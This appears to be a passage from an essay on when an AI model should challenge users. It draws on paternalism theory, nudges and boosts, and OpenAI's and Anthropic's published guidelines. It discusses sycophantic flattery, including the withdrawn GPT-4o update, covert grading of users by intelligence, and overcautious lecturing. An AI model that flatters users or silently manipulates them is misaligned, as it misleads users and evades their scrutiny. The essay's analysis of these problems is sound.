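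With invented figures of 5% for q, 2% for m, 20 hours each for B and L, and one minute for c, the expected gain is 60 minutes and the expected loss is about 24. But if the analyst has already considered the objection and rejected it, q, the chance that it exposes something she missed, might fall to 0.5%. Repeating it then has an expected gain of 6 minutes and an expected loss of about 25. The same calculation weighs against giving an expert objections that everyone in her field has heard. It leaves out any value the user places on being left alone, which would increase the loss.

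The fourth premise holds when the assistant makes its point in a single sentence that the user can skip. It becomes doubtful when the assistant repeats the point in every reply, or when a tired user gives in to end the argument.

Supporters of pushing back sometimes argue that no default is neutral. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument about "choice architecture", their name for how someone presents options. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and whatever it puts there will sell better. Similarly, an assistant that returns only successful tram lines influences the analyst even if it stays silent about the failures. But this doesn't show that the assistant should object, just as having to put some food at eye level doesn't show that it should be salad. Developers still have to argue that users are better off with the objection, and that users would agree.

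### Should an assistant treat intelligent users differently?

If highly intelligent users turned out to be more easily entrenched in their views, a developer might want an assistant to estimate each user's intelligence and challenge the more intelligent ones harder. Teachers adapt to their students, and assistants already adjust their vocabulary to each user.

The evidence doesn't support challenging users harder because they seem highly intelligent, since nobody has shown that assistants entrench the views of such users more than those of others. Even if someone had, the assistant would have to identify these users from their writing. If it tried to pick out the most intelligent tenth of 1,000 users, and was right about 90% of the people both inside and outside that group, it would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 and wrongly pick out 90 of the other 900. Half the people it challenged harder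 would then be chosen by mistake. A real assistant would probably do worse, because fluent prose partly reflects schooling and writing in one's first language, and a user may have pasted in text that another assistant wrote.

The policy would also reverse the usual justification for paternalism. Mill thought it could be right to interfere with children for their own good but wrong to do so with adults of sound mind, because adults can judge for themselves. Under this policy, the assistant would interfere more with people because they were better at judging. Protecting less able users instead would be closer to tradition but more insulting, and the assistant might withhold arguments from them that it gave freely to others.

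Secrecy makes both versions worse, because a user who doesn't know that an assistant has judged her intelligence can't correct the judgment. Telling her might not help much, since "I am challenging you because you are very intelligent" is flattery, and she may focus more on the compliment than on the challenge.

It is better for an assistant to adapt to what the analyst has told it about her model, whether she has answered the objection, and how much depends on the forecast. Most of this is visible in the conversation. The assistant can explain double-counting in one technical sentence to a transport economist and in a short paragraph to a councillor, but it should raise the same objection with both and hold to it equally firmly. A user's claim to expertise is a good reason to skip the basics, but accepting a weak answer because an expert gave it would be sycophancy.

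### Getting the user's consent

Pushing back is not paternalistic when the user has consented to it, and developers can ask for that consent in advance through a setting. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised more personalisation features that would give users "greater control over how ChatGPT behaves" (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). A user could turn on a setting that makes the assistant raise objections on a calm day and be glad of it later, before a difficult meeting. But many people never open a settings page, and those who most dislike criticism can use the same setting to turn objections off.

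The assistant could instead ask whether the user wants objections as well. This respects her choice each time, but she has to answer before she knows what the objection is. If the analyst expects a lecture on construction costs, she will say no and never hear about the bus passengers. If the assistant asks a more informative question, such as whether she wants to hear about a possible problem with her passenger count, it has already told her most of the objection. Asking in every conversation would also soon become tiresome.

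In a third design, the assistant does what she asked, adds one note, and then drops the subject unless she takes it up or produces something new and relevant. She hasn't consented to the note, but she can read it in a few seconds, and after that she decides. This seems the best default for someone in the analyst's position, with a setting for people who want more objections or none. If she later asks whether the forecast is sound, the assistant should still tell her about the bus passengers.

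Consent also matters to the difference between nudges and boosts. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) describes nudges as interventions that steer people while leaving them free to choose, and boosts as interventions that aim to improve people's ability to make decisions. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when the intervention stops. If a cafeteria moves its salad to a higher shelf and later moves it back to the bottom, people will probably go back to buying chips, but someone who has learned to read a nutrition label can do it in any shop.

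Putting the bus passengers at the top of the analyst's list, where she is most likely to notice them, would be a nudge. A boost would teach her to ask how good a list the assistant could have written if her forecast were wrong. She could use that question later with another assistant or a newspaper column. A boost needs her cooperation, so she can easily refuse it. It also doesn't depend on the assistant being right about trams.

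The line between nudges and boosts is blurred in practice. Dworkin notes that Sunstein counts warnings, reminders and disclosures of interest rates as nudges. That definition is broad enough to include the note about bus passengers. Boosts also take time, which the analyst doesn't have on a Friday afternoon. The assistant could reasonably give her the objection then and offer the lesson later. An able user may get more from the lesson than most people, because she can apply it to problems the assistant will never see.

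### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

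OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on flattery. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the current version still tells the model not to give people the answer it thinks they want to hear. An update in August 2026 had also clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026)), which would cover the analyst's question about why new tram lines so often beat their forecasts. Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Under that rule, Claude could respond kindly to the man with the grant application as long as what it said was true.

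OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to write one-sided briefs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions by default, but its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so persuasive writing that a user requests doesn't count as lying. Anthropic also lists needless caveats and unrequested lecturing among the faults of an overcautious assistant. A specific note about bus passengers should be acceptable by that standard, but a paragraph on the limits of forecasting probably wouldn't be.

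In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". This is very close to Cholbi's account of what makes paternalism wrong. Under OpenAI's guidance, the model may still consider how a user would respond to relevant information or an overlooked consequence, and may "surface these considerations and help the user reflect". But it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her actual decision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which sounds more like a boost than a nudge.

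Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and also to care about their long-term wellbeing. It wants Claude to help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights", which leaves the standard with the user. Under the constitution's test for hidden influence, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Secretly grading users by intelligence would be hard to reconcile with that test. OpenAI's new guidance on context is less clear on this point. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and should do so silently or naturally where it can. That is harmless when it saves a user from repeating that she works on trams, but she couldn't object to a silent estimate of her intelligence.

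Neither document says how often a model should repeat an objection that a user has dismissed, so a lot depends on how the companies train their models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those tests predate the current documents, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.
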